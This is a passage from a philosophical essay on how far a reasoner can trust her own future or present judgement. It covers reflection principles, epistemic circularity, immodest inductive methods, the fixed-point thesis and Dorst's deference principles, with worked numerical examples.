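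Demski answered that logical induction fills in the missing details, with a logical inductor as the virtuous process. But he told another reader that two logical inductors need not trust each other. They should eventually do so on questions where they get enough feedback, but on sentences that no proof will ever settle, one has no reason to defer to the other, even if the other has thought for vastly longer. A logical inductor does come to trust the sequence of credences given by its own mathematical definition, but not whatever credences its computer will produce tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might corrupt the calculation.

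A logical inductor's program defines each later stage of its process, so it also defines what counts as continuing that process. The woman with the population question has no such program. Even if she could use one to identify which later thoughts were hers, she would still have to decide whether those thoughts were good.

### Learning that does no harm

Another approach is to ask how a change of mind would affect one's decisions. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who can get information for free, and who will condition on it, never expects to do worse by waiting for it before she decides. Whatever she learns, she will choose the act that looks best given that information. She now judges that act to be at least as good, given the same information, as the one she would have chosen without it. Averaging over everything she might learn gives Good's result.

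Skyrms extended the theorem to what he calls black-box learning, where nobody can say what the reasoner will learn, such as a year of philosophical reflection. In this version, strong self-trust replaces conditioning, because a reasoner who has it already agrees with the decisions she would make later.

Huttegger (2014), in *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, reverses this. He starts from the postulate that a genuine learning experience can't lead a person to make foreseeably worse decisions than she could have made before it, and derives Reflection from that. To see roughly why, suppose she now thinks that if her credence in X later reaches 0.9, the probability of X will be only 0.7. If somebody offers her a ticket that pays a dollar if X is true, for 80 cents, when and only when she reaches that credence, she will buy it, and she can see now that she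 will be overpaying by ten cents.

Suppose she is offered a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $2 otherwise. At a credence of 0.5, its expected value is 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50, so she turns it down and gets nothing. She would accept it at any credence above two thirds. If she instead decides only after the coin-toss pill or the year of study has moved her credence to 0.9 or 0.1, she will accept at 0.9 and refuse at 0.1.

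With the pill, she has a 25 percent chance of ending up at 0.9 with X true, and a 25 percent chance of ending up there with X false. By her current probabilities, the opportunity to decide later is worth 0.25 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25, so she would be better off refusing the bet before taking the pill. With the year of study, the two chances are 45 percent and 5 percent, and the opportunity is worth 0.45 × $1 − 0.05 × $2 = $0.35, so only the study counts as learning.

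The test also gives sensible results in the other examples. A woman on LSQ might step off a roof. The man who has forgotten his spaghetti would bet at bad odds that he hadn't eaten it, even though he reasons well from what he remembers.

The test covers every possible decision, however, so passing it on one bet is not enough. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her year of study will affect her just as the pill would, and that she won't notice. Her present credence in X, given that she ends up at 0.9, is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The opportunity to take the original bet later is still worth $0.29. But after the year she would also pay 88 cents for a dollar ticket on X, which is two cents more than she now thinks it would be worth, so the year fails the test.

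Presumably almost any real year of thought would fail too. It seems more useful to ask how large the expected errors are and whether they would affect the decisions she is likely to face. Briggs's correction gives their size, here 0.04.

Someone who doesn't like to think of beliefs as bets can use accuracy instead. Huttegger measures the error of a credence in X by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if X is true and 0 if X is false. If the woman stays at 0.5, her error will be 0.25 whether or not X is true. She expects an error of 0.41 after the pill and 0.09 after the year of study. More generally, Huttegger proves that if her present credence in X, conditional on her later holding some credence in X, differs from that later credence, she expects to be more accurate by correcting the later one. Accuracy suits population ethics better than the bet, because she can care about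 being right even if nobody will ever pay out.

All these figures come from her own present opinions. The study is worth $0.35 to her because she already thinks it would lead her to the truth nine times out of ten. A man who believes that the pill puts people in touch with a higher reality could assign it the same 45 and 5 percent, and it would be worth $0.35 to him too. He can do the calculation correctly and conclude that taking the pill is a way of learning. The test can show that he trusts the pill and she doesn't, and how much money each would stake on it, but not which of them has a good reason.

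Redescribing the change as ordinary conditioning doesn't settle the matter either. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that one can represent a shift from present credences to a set of possible later ones as conditioning if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. The pill's two possible credences in X average to the woman's present one, so such a model is easy to construct. In it, a signal has an even chance of appearing, and X is 90 percent likely if it appears and 10 percent likely if it doesn't. The numbers match, although the only thing that actually happened was a coin toss.

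### Books, arguments and other people

So far the disruptions have mostly come from outside and the thinking from inside, but a year of thought about population ethics also consists largely of outside influences, such as books, arguments with friends and lectures. If she shut all of these out and relied on whatever her own mind produced when left alone, she would probably think worse, and her moods could still sway her.

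A reader of Demski's essay pointed out that human thinking involves interacting with the environment, and that even a logical inductor receives a stream of proven statements, which it trusts to be true. The reader asked what distinguishes the influences that corrupt such a process from the ones that don't, and got no answer.

Admitting only true information would not rule out disruption, because the reasoner could still respond to it incorrectly. Briggs's condition for Reflection requires the information to be true, but also assumes that the reasoner will respond to it correctly. Another of Demski's readers gave an example of why that is difficult. In wartime, an enemy deliberately sends a general some verifiably true information about where its forces are. The general can believe every word and still not know what to conclude, because that depends on why the enemy revealed these facts and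 not others. A one-sided book about population ethics could mislead the woman in the same way without containing a false sentence.

She might instead ask, before reading a book, how likely it would be to convince her if its conclusion were false. If it would be just as likely to convince her either way, she shouldn't treat being convinced as evidence. The listener reasons this way to arrive at 0.95 for Persi, but she knows that he guesses one time in ten and that half his guesses are right. The woman with the population question has no comparable figures for moral philosophers, or for herself as a reader of them.

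She also can't list the acceptable arguments in advance, because the argument that ought to change her mind may be one that nobody has thought of yet. She will have to judge it when she sees it, by whatever standards she has then. If her year has gone badly, those standards may be damaged too.

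## Whether self-trust can be justified without circularity

The woman with the population question might try to test her standards before she relies on them. She could list the moral questions she has thought about for a long time, such as whether to eat meat, and count how often her final view was better than her first hunch. But she would have to use the standards she was testing to decide which view was better, so she would probably give them a good record even if they were bad.

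William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, finds the same difficulty with eyesight. A woman believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A friend can check by looking for himself, setting up a camera, or having a machine read the photographs, but every method eventually requires someone to look at something. Suppose he checks a large sample of such beliefs, finds that 97 percent were true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. He has no reason to accept his premises unless he already trusts his senses. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, as distinct from the usual kind, in which the conclusion appears among the premises.

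He calls a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection, deduction and induction are probably all basic. Thinking about population ethics for a year would involve all of them.

### A fuel gauge checked against itself

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example of this kind of argument going wrong. Roxanne's car has a working fuel gauge, but she has never checked that it works. On the first day the needle points to "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", so she infers that it is right this time. The next day it reads a quarter, and she reasons in the same way. After ten days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable. Titelbaum sets out this reasoning, which philosophers call bootstrapping,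 as a series of small deductions followed by one induction, and each step looks acceptable.

Suppose Roxanne initially thought it equally likely that the gauge always worked and that its needle stopped at random on one of four marks. If she had measured the fuel with a dipstick each day for ten days, a random needle would have had a one in four chance of matching the dipstick on any given day, and about a one in a million chance of matching it on all ten. Ten matches would therefore have made her almost certain that the gauge worked. But she read the fuel level from the gauge itself, so she would have recorded ten matches whether or not it worked, and her credence that it works should still be one half.

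Vogel used the example to criticize reliabilism. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* describes a version in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no evidence against it. The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. Roxanne's beliefs about her tank therefore seem justified, and she can apparently use them to reach a justified belief that the gauge is reliable without ever testing it.

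The obvious remedy is to say that a source gives people knowledge only if they already know it is reliable. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses this principle, which comes from Stewart Cohen. Under this principle, nobody could begin to acquire knowledge, because to learn that her first source was reliable, a person would need another source that she already knew to be reliable.

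Many philosophers, including Alston, therefore reject the principle and allow what Cohen called basic knowledge, which people get from a source before they know that it is reliable. McBride's companion chapter, *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, explains why this seems to make some knowledge too easy. Suppose a shopper sees a table that looks red, and so comes to know that it is red. She can then deduce that it is not a white table under red light, without checking the lighting.

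Alston accepts some circularity. In his view, a perceptual belief may be justified simply because it comes from experience in the normal way and the believer has no strong reason to doubt it. If the believer must also be justified in believing that such experiences are reliable, it seems arbitrary not to require a further justified belief that experience combined with *this* belief is reliable, and so on forever. The requirements have to stop somewhere, and Alston asks why we should add even the first.

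If he is right, the friend at the window can be justified in believing each of his premises, and his argument can justify the conclusion. It still can't rationally persuade anyone who seriously doubts the senses, because that person would reject the premises. Alston considers this a fairly small drawback. Most people who question the senses are in Descartes's position in the *Meditations*. They continue to rely on their senses and only wonder whether doing so is rational, and the argument can give them a reason to think it is.

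However, someone with a much worse source can give a similar argument. The philosopher Stephen Barker imagined a fortune-teller who wanted to know whether crystal-gazing was reliable. She looked into her crystal ball and saw the answer "Yes". Alston can say that her belief is unjustified because gazing into a crystal ball, unlike looking out of a window, doesn't justify any belief. That is surely true, but she can't discover it by consulting the ball again. The woman with the population question wants to know whether her way of thinking is more like the window or the ball.

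### Trust without prior proof

Several philosophers have argued that a person may trust her own reasoning without first finding a non-circular justification for doing so. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), Richard Foley holds that any inquiry, including one into whether we ought to trust our own faculties and opinions, requires some trust in them. Someone who refused to trust her reasoning until she had a proof of its reliability couldn't follow the proof. She couldn't make much use of her doubts either, since she would need to reason to see what followed from them. So it seems unfair to criticise people for lacking a guarantee that nobody could have. Foley doesn't think this allows them to believe whatever they like, because their opinions also have to survive their own critical scrutiny.

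Crispin Wright's paper *Warrant for Nothing* (2004) describes more exactly what a person may take for granted. She is entitled to trust a presupposition of her inquiry without any evidence if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure. This seems to give the right result for Roxanne. She is not entitled to trust her untested gauge in this way, because she could check it by reading a dipstick, and her eyesight is more secure than the gauge. She may well be entitled to trust her eyesight without evidence.

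Population ethics is a harder case. Informed and careful people have spent decades on it and still disagree, so at least some of them have reached the wrong answer. The woman might therefore reasonably doubt that long and careful thought works here. Even if she has an entitlement, someone who relies on quite different presuppositions might have one too.

Ralph Wedgwood is less worried by this kind of disagreement. In his contribution to Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010), he argues that it is rational to have a fundamental kind of trust in one's own moral intuitions, and that nobody can have the same kind of trust in another person's. If so, the woman and her brother could each listen to the other's reasons and still rationally be more confident in their own view. But his argument would apply equally to whatever intuitions she has at the end of the year, so it doesn't help her choose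 how to spend the year.

*Self-Trust* (Keith Lehrer, 1997) treats the circularity as part of the justification. A person accepts, among other things, that she is trustworthy in what she accepts. This principle gives her a reason to accept her other beliefs and, because she accepts it too, a reason to accept the principle itself. Lehrer compares it to the keystone of an arch, which supports the other stones and is supported by them. The approach is attractive because it leaves no belief without a reason. But the principle supports her other beliefs only if she is in fact trustworthy, and a person with terrible judgement could reason in the same way.

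### Examining one's mind with one's mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, objects to the idea that justification ends with something people must simply assume. In his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he recommends treating "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question and answering it with everything one knows. A person can consider how well her brain has worked on various kinds of problem and where it came from. Natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at learning from experience, but it shaped ours for life on the savanna, so she should be more careful when she does mathematics. She has to use her present mind throughout, and Yudkowsky sees no advantage in using less of it than she could.

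This kind of examination can lead someone to reject the beliefs she examines, which seems to be its main advantage over Roxanne's. Yudkowsky points out that people who lose their religion notice, while they still believe, that nobody is answering their prayers. A person can find that one of her principles fails by her present standards, replace it, and then re-examine everything using the new one.

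Someone who adds up a long column of figures twice and gets different totals knows that she has made a mistake. If the totals agree, she probably hasn't slipped at random, but she may have misread the same figure both times. The woman with the population question can run similar checks on herself. She could see whether her answer changes when she imagines herself as one of the barely happy people, or when she returns to the question in a better mood. Conflicting answers would show that something was wrong, but matching answers would only rule out the faults that would have made them differ.

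Adam Elga gives a related example in another chapter of Feldman and Warfield's volume. If someone knows that a group of advisers always agree with one another, and one of them disagrees with her, she learns nothing new from hearing that a second disagrees too. A person's own repeated judgements are partly like those advisers' opinions.

In a follow-up essay, *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky notes that five accurate maps of a city will agree, but so will an imaginary map and four copies of it. He concludes that consistency on reflection is a side effect of getting things right and deserves no special trust in itself.

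He also separates the question of whether induction works from why it works. In his view, people may use induction to answer the first question, as they would for any other prediction, but "because induction works" is a circular answer to the second. He had a practical case in mind, a self-modifying AI deciding whether to rewrite the part of itself that performs induction. He argues that if its designers wouldn't want it to give up induction, they should not adopt a philosophy in which induction can't be justified.

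Yudkowsky admits that he has no formal account of how this kind of reflection differs from circular logic. He relies on common sense to tell them apart, and expects that some people will call anything a reflective loop, even a scrap of paper with "Trust me" written on it. The lack of a formal account is a serious gap for anyone unsure whether their own common sense is reliable.

### Methods that rate themselves best

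If a reasoner examines her own way of thinking and approves of it, does her approval give her any reason to trust it? David Lewis took up this question in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method, in his sense, is a systematic way of getting from evidence to credences. People can use such a method to estimate how accurate various inductive methods are, including the one they are using. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate.

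Lewis thinks it would be unreasonable to trust a method unless it is immodest, meaning that its own estimates rank it as the most accurate. Suppose a woman trusts a method and uses it to estimate that another is more accurate. If she really trusts the first method and wants to be accurate, she should switch to the second. If the second method's estimates favour a third, she should switch again, and she can settle only when she reaches an immodest one. Lewis therefore calls immodesty "a necessary condition for stable trust". He doesn't consider it sufficient, since the fortune-teller's method is immodest too.

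Lewis worked this out for a family of methods due to Rudolf Carnap. Suppose a woman draws balls from an urn holding a very large number of red and white balls. She adds λ imaginary balls to her sample, half of them red and half white, and takes the proportion of red in the enlarged sample as her credence that the next ball will be red. A larger λ makes her more cautious. If she has drawn ten balls, all red, and uses λ = 2, she adds one of each colour, and her credence is 11/12, or about 92 percent.

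She can now ask which λ would be most accurate. The measure of accuracy, also Carnap's, is the average squared error in estimating the proportion of each colour from samples of a given size, including samples she hasn't drawn. Let r be the true proportion of red balls, and let S be her expected value of r² + (1 − r)². The λ that she estimates to be best is then

$$\lambda' = \frac{1 - S}{S - 1/2}$$

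With λ = 2 and ten red balls, S is about 0.86 and the formula gives roughly 0.39. If she switches to that value, she becomes 98 percent sure that the next ball will be red. Repeating the calculation gives about 0.07, which makes her more than 99 percent sure. Each switch brings her closer to λ = 0, where she adds no imaginary balls and is certain that every ball is red. If the urn were like that, she would never go wrong by assuming that the rest of it matched her sample, so at λ = 0 she rates her own method best and stops switching.

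Lewis proved that for any given sample, exactly one method in the family is immodest. If every ball drawn so far has been the same colour, that method is the one with λ = 0, even after a single draw. It would then be certain about the whole urn after seeing one ball, which, as he says, is absurd. He still required immodesty and preferred to give up Carnap's measure of accuracy.

With a more familiar measure, immodesty excludes almost nobody. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of p in some claim and measures error by squared distance from the truth, as Huttegger does. The error she expects from a credence of x is

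$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$$

Her expected error is smallest when x equals p, so she expects her own credence to do better than any other number. The woman with the population question, at 0.6, expects an error of 0.24 from her own credence and 0.33 from her brother's credence of 0.3. He expects 0.21 from his and 0.30 from hers. Each expects the other's credence to do worse by 0.09. She can still expect to do better after a year of study, because her later credence would depend on what she learned, so she couldn't pick it now.

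Elga argues that anyone who gives consistent advice has to approve of it. He develops an example from Lewis in which consumer magazines rate consumer magazines. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X, while *Smart Shopper* tells its readers to buy only toaster Y. If *Consumer Reports* also tells its readers to follow *Smart Shopper* instead, its advice is inconsistent, because those readers would have to buy only toaster X and only toaster Y.

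Elga also thinks that no fundamental inductive method can coherently recommend a rival over itself. A method is fundamental if no other method governs or evaluates it. Suppose such a method prescribes one set of beliefs for someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow. It also tells her to switch to a rival method as soon as she sees lightning, but the rival prescribes different beliefs once the rainbow appears, so she can't follow all of these instructions.

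He then imagines a picky reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. The editors reply that when they recommend a toaster, they present their recommendation as a good one, so they can't also say that contrary advice is better. This is a fair defence against the charge of bias, but readers learn nothing about toasters from the magazine's rating of itself, because editors who had never tested a toaster would have to give themselves the top rating for the same reason.

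Elga's argument allows people to change how they think. The woman with the population question may stop arguing with her friends if she decides that it only makes her stubborn, because she can judge that habit by her other standards. The contradiction also arises only if the method already contains an instruction for lightning followed by a rainbow. A reasoner with fluid updates has no complete list of instructions, so a book could persuade her to reason differently without contradicting anything she had laid down. Lewis's point would still apply to her, though. If she already thought another way of reasoning was more accurate, she would have no good reason to wait for the book.

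### The reasoner who expects failure to bring success

Yudkowsky illustrates how self-approval can go wrong by imagining a species of minds who believe that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep reasoning in a way that never works, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

Suppose a man has seen the sun rise on each of the last 98 mornings. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives him a credence of 99/100 that the sun will rise tomorrow. A woman uses the same rule with the outcomes swapped, so she is 99 percent sure that it won't rise. She has been wrong nearly every morning so far, but her prediction for tomorrow will be right if the sun stays down, so she must also be 99 percent sure that her method will work this time. Each of them expects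 a squared error of 0.0099 from their own credence and 0.9703 from the other's.

She also meets all the conditions of coherence. Her rule determines a probability for every possible sequence of mornings, and she conditions on each sunrise as it comes. If she knows her own rule, she has strong self-trust as well. A bookie who knew no more than she does couldn't guarantee himself a profit, although he would probably soon win a lot of money from her.

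Reasoning like hers is correct in some situations. Yudkowsky considers someone who has drawn three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If the urn's maker chose a fixed proportion of red at random, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour and nobody puts the drawn balls back, the chance is 7/11, because the white ones are running out. The formula for updating works equally well with either assumption, so a person can't use it to decide whether mornings are more like the first urn or the second.

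The man will want to point out that his method has worked in the past and hers hasn't. But that is an inductive argument for induction. Lipton explains in *Tracking Track Records* that Hume's sceptical argument treats this defence as viciously circular, even if induction has a good record. The woman agrees about the record but takes it as evidence for her own method.

Yudkowsky asks whether most possible minds that had become consistent on reflection would be mistaken. He answers that human minds didn't arise at random, and that evolution would have eliminated minds that expect past patterns to reverse. This is a good reason for the rest of us to be glad that we don't think that way, but someone who does could reply that evolution will soon favour minds like hers because it has always eliminated them before. The argument helps even less with population ethics, since our ancestors' survival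 didn't depend on having the right view about huge populations of barely happy people.

The man should still keep his method. If he used it and found that hers was more accurate, he would have to stop trusting it, so he can trust his method only while he approves of it. But she approves of her method just as firmly, so neither of them can offer approval as evidence of being right. The woman with the population question is in a similar position before her year of study. If she thought, by her own best standards, that the year would make her views worse, she would have good reason to distrust whatever she came to believe. Thinking that it will make them better isn't evidence that it will, because the woman who expects no sunrise has the same confidence in her own method.

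## Trusting one's judgement while unsure what rationality requires

The woman with the population question approves of her own standards of reasoning but suspects they may be wrong. For example, she might give too much or too little weight to her first reactions. A critic could say that she is irrational, because a fully rational person would know what rationality requires. If the critic is right, she needs better standards, and there is little point in asking how far to trust the ones she has.

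### Mistakes about rationality

Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) defends a view close to the critic's. His fixed-point thesis holds that a mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality. Most false beliefs can be rational given misleading evidence, as when someone reads a misprinted timetable and thinks her train leaves at six. But Titelbaum argues that no evidence could make it rational to hold a false belief about what rationality requires. He restricts the thesis to truths that people can know without observation.

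He starts from the principle, which most philosophers accept, that nobody can rationally hold a belief while believing that rationality forbids it. Philosophers call this combination akratic. Suppose the woman's evidence requires her to believe that the smaller population is better, but also permits her to believe that rationality forbids that belief. If she holds the second belief without the first, she is irrational because she lacks a belief her evidence requires. If she holds both, she is irrational because she is akratic. So her evidence can't permit the second belief.

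Brian Weatherson rejects the principle about akrasia. In his example, a man with an axe asks Frances where her flatmate is. She ought to lie to him, but brilliant Kantian professors have given her excellent evidence that lying is wrong. Weatherson concludes that she should lie while believing that she shouldn't. Titelbaum replies that whatever makes the professors worth believing also makes their advice worth following, so if their testimony is strong enough to support her belief, it also changes what it is rational for her to do.

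He also tries to explain why testimony can't support such beliefs. Suppose rationality required people to believe every reliable authority. An authority could then tell someone that it is irrational to believe authorities. She would have to believe this, and so hold a belief she considered irrational. An exception for statements that contradict the rule doesn't solve the problem, because the authority could instead say that either it is irrational to believe authorities or she has no hands. She can see her hands, so she would infer the first part. Titelbaum concludes that every rule needs a much broader exception, under which no evidence ever makes it rational to believe a falsehood about what rationality requires.

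The thesis rules out false beliefs about rationality but does not require true ones, so the woman with the population question can suspend judgement about which standards are correct. Titelbaum also leaves room for the view that rationality requires only what is sufficiently obvious or accessible to the person. On that view, she may not be irrational for failing to follow a principle of good reasoning that no amount of thought would lead her to.

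### A warning to a pilot

Misleading evidence about one's own competence is a harder case for the thesis. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, describes Bill, an airline pilot. Ground control warns him that his cockpit oxygen has a 99 percent chance of soon running low. The shortage would make his credences slightly irrational, but he would feel as though he were thinking perfectly. In fact the air stays normal and Bill remains perfectly rational. Elga argues that until ground control tells him this, he should be unsure whether his credences are the rational ones. He would be overconfident if he were certain that the oxygen had stayed normal.

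Suppose that during those minutes Bill correctly works out from his instruments that he has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. He should still doubt his calculation. One can explain why without calling him akratic. The readings alone required him to be confident, but the readings together with the warning do not.

But Bill may also come to believe that the readings never supported his answer. This is false, and he could in principle have known that without further observation. The belief is therefore irrational under the fixed-point thesis, which covers mistakes about what rationality requires in any situation, including what Bill should have believed without the warning. Titelbaum defends this wide scope by arguing that every plausible explanation he has found of why people can't be rationally mistaken about their own situation also applies to other situations. The explanation of Bill's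 case seems to be an exception. Titelbaum could reply that no warning outweighs Bill's justification for correct arithmetic, but a pilot who relied on that would be reckless.

Disagreement raises the same issue. Titelbaum accepts that when two equally informed people disagree, the one who judged the evidence correctly should not change their opinion. Dorst, in *Evidence* (2020), argues the opposite with a picture of two spoons. Suppose a woman is 70 percent confident that the top spoon is longer, and certain that 70 percent is the rational credence. Her colleague Disa has the same evidence but is less confident. The woman will conclude that Disa has misjudged the evidence, and will ignore her. Dorst thinks she should take Disa's doubts seriously, which she can do only if she was already unsure that 70 percent was the rational credence.

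Philosophers call uncertainty about whether one's own credences are the rational ones "modesty". (Lewis's immodest methods, which rate themselves the most accurate, are a separate matter. A method can do that without being certain that it is the rational one.)

### The unmarked clock

Elga also discusses a case of modesty, from Timothy Williamson, that doesn't depend on a brain malfunction. A woman glances at an unmarked clock whose minute hand moves in one-minute jumps. The clock reads 12:17. Given her eyesight, she should be 99 percent sure that the time is within a minute of 12:17, and divide her credence about equally between 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. If the clock had read 12:18, she should have divided it between 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19. Since she can't tell exactly what the clock reads, she can't tell exactly what she should believe.

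Titelbaum sets this case aside because the woman is unsure what her evidence is, rather than what rationality requires of someone with that evidence. So modesty could sometimes be rational even if the fixed-point thesis is true.

Let H be the claim that the time is within a minute of 12:17. If the clock reads 12:17, the woman looking at it is correct to have high credence in H. If it reads 12:16 or 12:18, the rational credence in H is only about two thirds. She therefore thinks her credence is probably too high and certainly not too low. This looks like the attitude of Elga's Pangloss, who is 99 percent confident that some peace talks will succeed but also believes that he is often too optimistic about such things and never too pessimistic. Pangloss seems irrational, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

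### Why full deference rules out modesty

What a person thinks about rationality should have some effect on her other beliefs. Elga's example is Joe, who is certain that he should be 99 percent confident of rain but is only 1 percent confident. To state a general principle, let π(X) be a person's own credence in X, and let P(X) be the rational credence for her to have, whatever that is. P₁, P₂ and so on are the complete sets of credences that she thinks might be the rational ones. The natural principle is a form of strong self-trust, with the rational credences in place of her future ones:

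$$\pi(X \mid P = P_i) = P_i(X)$$

In words, if she supposes that a certain set of credences is the rational one, she agrees with it under that supposition.

This principle rules out modesty. To see why, let X be the claim that P_i is the rational set of credences. The left-hand side becomes her credence that P_i is rational, given that it is, which must be 1. So the right-hand side must be 1 as well:

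$$P_i(P = P_i) = 1$$

The same argument applies to every candidate, so she can satisfy the principle only if she is certain that rationality requires people to be certain of what it requires. If she thinks Bill's doubts might be rational, she violates the principle.

Elga compares the candidates to a panel of purported experts, one of whom is the true expert. Suppose one panellist is called Sherlock and isn't sure that he is the true expert. Somebody who supposes that he is has information that Sherlock lacks. She should therefore adopt the credences Sherlock would have if he learned it too:

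$$\pi(X \mid P = P_i) = P_i(X \mid P = P_i)$$

This amended principle distinguishes the woman at the clock from Pangloss. If she learned that the rational credence in H was two thirds, she could infer that the clock read 12:16 or 12:18. Either reading would make H true, so she should become even more confident of it. If Pangloss learned that the rational credence in success was two thirds, he would learn only that he had been too optimistic, and he should lower his credence.

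*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects to Elga's use of the example. On this view, an ideal reasoner makes only random errors, which are as likely to go one way as the other, and no systematic errors, like those of a bathroom scale that always reads two pounds too heavy. A woman who knew that her credence in H was never too low would then presumably have lowered it already. But lowering it would make her less accurate. If she ignores the remaining 1 percent, H is true at all three times she considers possible. The rational credence in H averages 7/9, or about 78 percent, over those times, and adopting that figure would take her further from the truth at each of them.

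### A standard that points the wrong way

Elga's principle is compatible with deferring to a standard that one expects to be wrong. Suppose the woman with the population question has equal credence that the small population is better and that the huge one is. The table compares two views she might have about what the rational credence would be in each case. The fourth column gives the average of the two rational credences, and the last gives what she would expect to gain by letting an expert with the rational credences place an even one-dollar bet for her.

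| View of the rational standard | Rational credence in "small is better" if that is true | The same credence if it is false | Average | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points towards the truth | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | $1 |
| Points away from the truth | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | −$1 |

On the first view, the expert is always more confident of the true answer, so he bets correctly. On the second, he always bets on the wrong answer. He is modest on both views, because he isn't sure which population is better and so isn't sure which credences are rational.

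Both views satisfy Elga's principle. If she supposes that a particular set of credences is the rational one, she can infer which population is better, and so could the expert. Dorst and his co-authors use the same numbers to show that a person can obey the principle while certain that the expert is mistaken.

A version of the martingale condition does even worse. If she required her credence of 0.5 to equal the average rational credence, she would reject the helpful standard and accept the one that always misleads her.

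In a similar example from Dorst, Sybil and Phan know that one of them has the rational credences. Each is 90 percent confident that it is the other, so whichever of them has the rational credences is confident of the wrong answer. Dorst argues that no acceptable theory of rationality can allow this, because it would leave people unable to say why they should follow their evidence.

### Dorst's Trust

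Dorst's solution is to defer to lower limits instead of exact values:

$$\pi(q \mid P(q) \geq t) \geq t$$

Simple Trust is the principle that one's credence in q should be at least t, given that the rational credence in q is at least t. A stronger version, Trust, requires the same after one has taken any further information into account.

Suppose a panel consists of Imani, who is certain that she is the expert, and a man who thinks the expert is equally likely to be either of them. If he learns that the expert is exactly 50 percent confident that Imani is the expert, he can infer that he is the expert himself, and his confidence that Imani is should fall to 0. If he learns only that the expert is *at least* 50 percent confident, he can't rule out either of them, so he should stay at 50 percent. If he learns that the expert is at least 70 percent confident, the expert must be Imani, and he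 should become certain of it. In both cases where he learns only a lower limit, he ends up at least as confident as that limit.

Dorst gives a general argument for the principle. If learning that the rational credence in q was at least t made someone *less* confident of q, she would have to think q more likely to be true when the rational credence was low than when it was high. But she should expect rational credences to tend to be higher in truths than in falsehoods, so the news shouldn't lower her confidence in q. For the same reason, it wouldn't lower the confidence of the expert, who has the rational credence and so would remain at least t confident. Since she should respond to the news as the expert would, she should also be at least t confident.

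The woman with the population question can use this principle to take account of her uncertainty about rationality. Suppose she is 80 percent sure that the rational credence in "small is better" is at least 0.75. Her own credence must then be at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, even though she can't say exactly what the rational credence is or how to work it out. Similarly, someone whose credence in a claim is 0.1 can be at most 50 percent confident that the rational credence is 0.2 or more, because otherwise her own credence would have to be above 0.1.

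### Letting the expert decide

Dorst wanted a principle for when a person should let the expert make her decisions, and he conjectured that Trust was sufficient, whatever the decision. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with three possible worlds. A bet wins $29 in world 1, loses $3 in world 2 and loses $13 in world 3.

| | Credences in worlds 1, 2 and 3 | Expected value of the bet |
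|---|---|---|
| Expert, if world 1 is actual | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | $6.90 |
| Expert, if world 2 is actual | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | $0.30 |
| Expert, if world 3 is actual | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | $0.60 |
| The person deferring | 0.17, 0.56, 0.27 | −$0.26 |

A computer check confirmed that the person satisfies Trust. Yet the expert will accept the bet in every world, and the person expects it to lose 26 cents, so she would rather decline it herself.

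Trust fails here because it covers only credences in claims, while a decision depends on the expected value of a quantity, such as a payoff. The authors therefore extend the principle to every quantity X:

$$E_\pi[X \mid E_P[X] \geq t] \geq t$$

Total trust says that, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, one's own estimate should be at least t. If X is 1 when some claim is true and 0 when it is false, total trust reduces to Simple Trust. In the counterexample, the expert's estimate of the payoff is at least 30 cents. Because this is true in every world, the person learns nothing from being told it. Her own estimate stays at −26 cents, so she lacks total trust.

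Their main theorem is that a person totally trusts an expert if and only if, for every decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing any particular option herself. It applies when there are finitely many possible worlds and options.

One half of the proof supposes that total trust fails, so that a person's own estimate of X, given that the expert estimates it at t or more, is below t. If the choice is between X and a fixed sum slightly less than t, the expert will choose X in exactly those cases, and the person thinks X is then worth less than the fixed sum. She would therefore rather take the fixed sum herself than let the expert choose.

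For the other half, suppose she has total trust and there are two charities, A and B. Let X be the extra good her money would do at B. Ignoring ties, the expert will choose B only when his estimate of X is at least 0. By total trust, she also expects X to be at least 0 in those cases, so she can't expect to lose by letting him switch from A to B. The same is true with the charities swapped. The proof for more than two options is harder but also finds some quantity for which total trust would have to fail.

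In the earlier table, she totally trusts the standard that points towards the truth, but not the one that points away from it. She can have total trust even though the expert is modest and she doesn't satisfy the condition on averages. If the helpful credences were her own future ones, the bookie who profits from violations of the martingale condition could take a guaranteed five cents from her.

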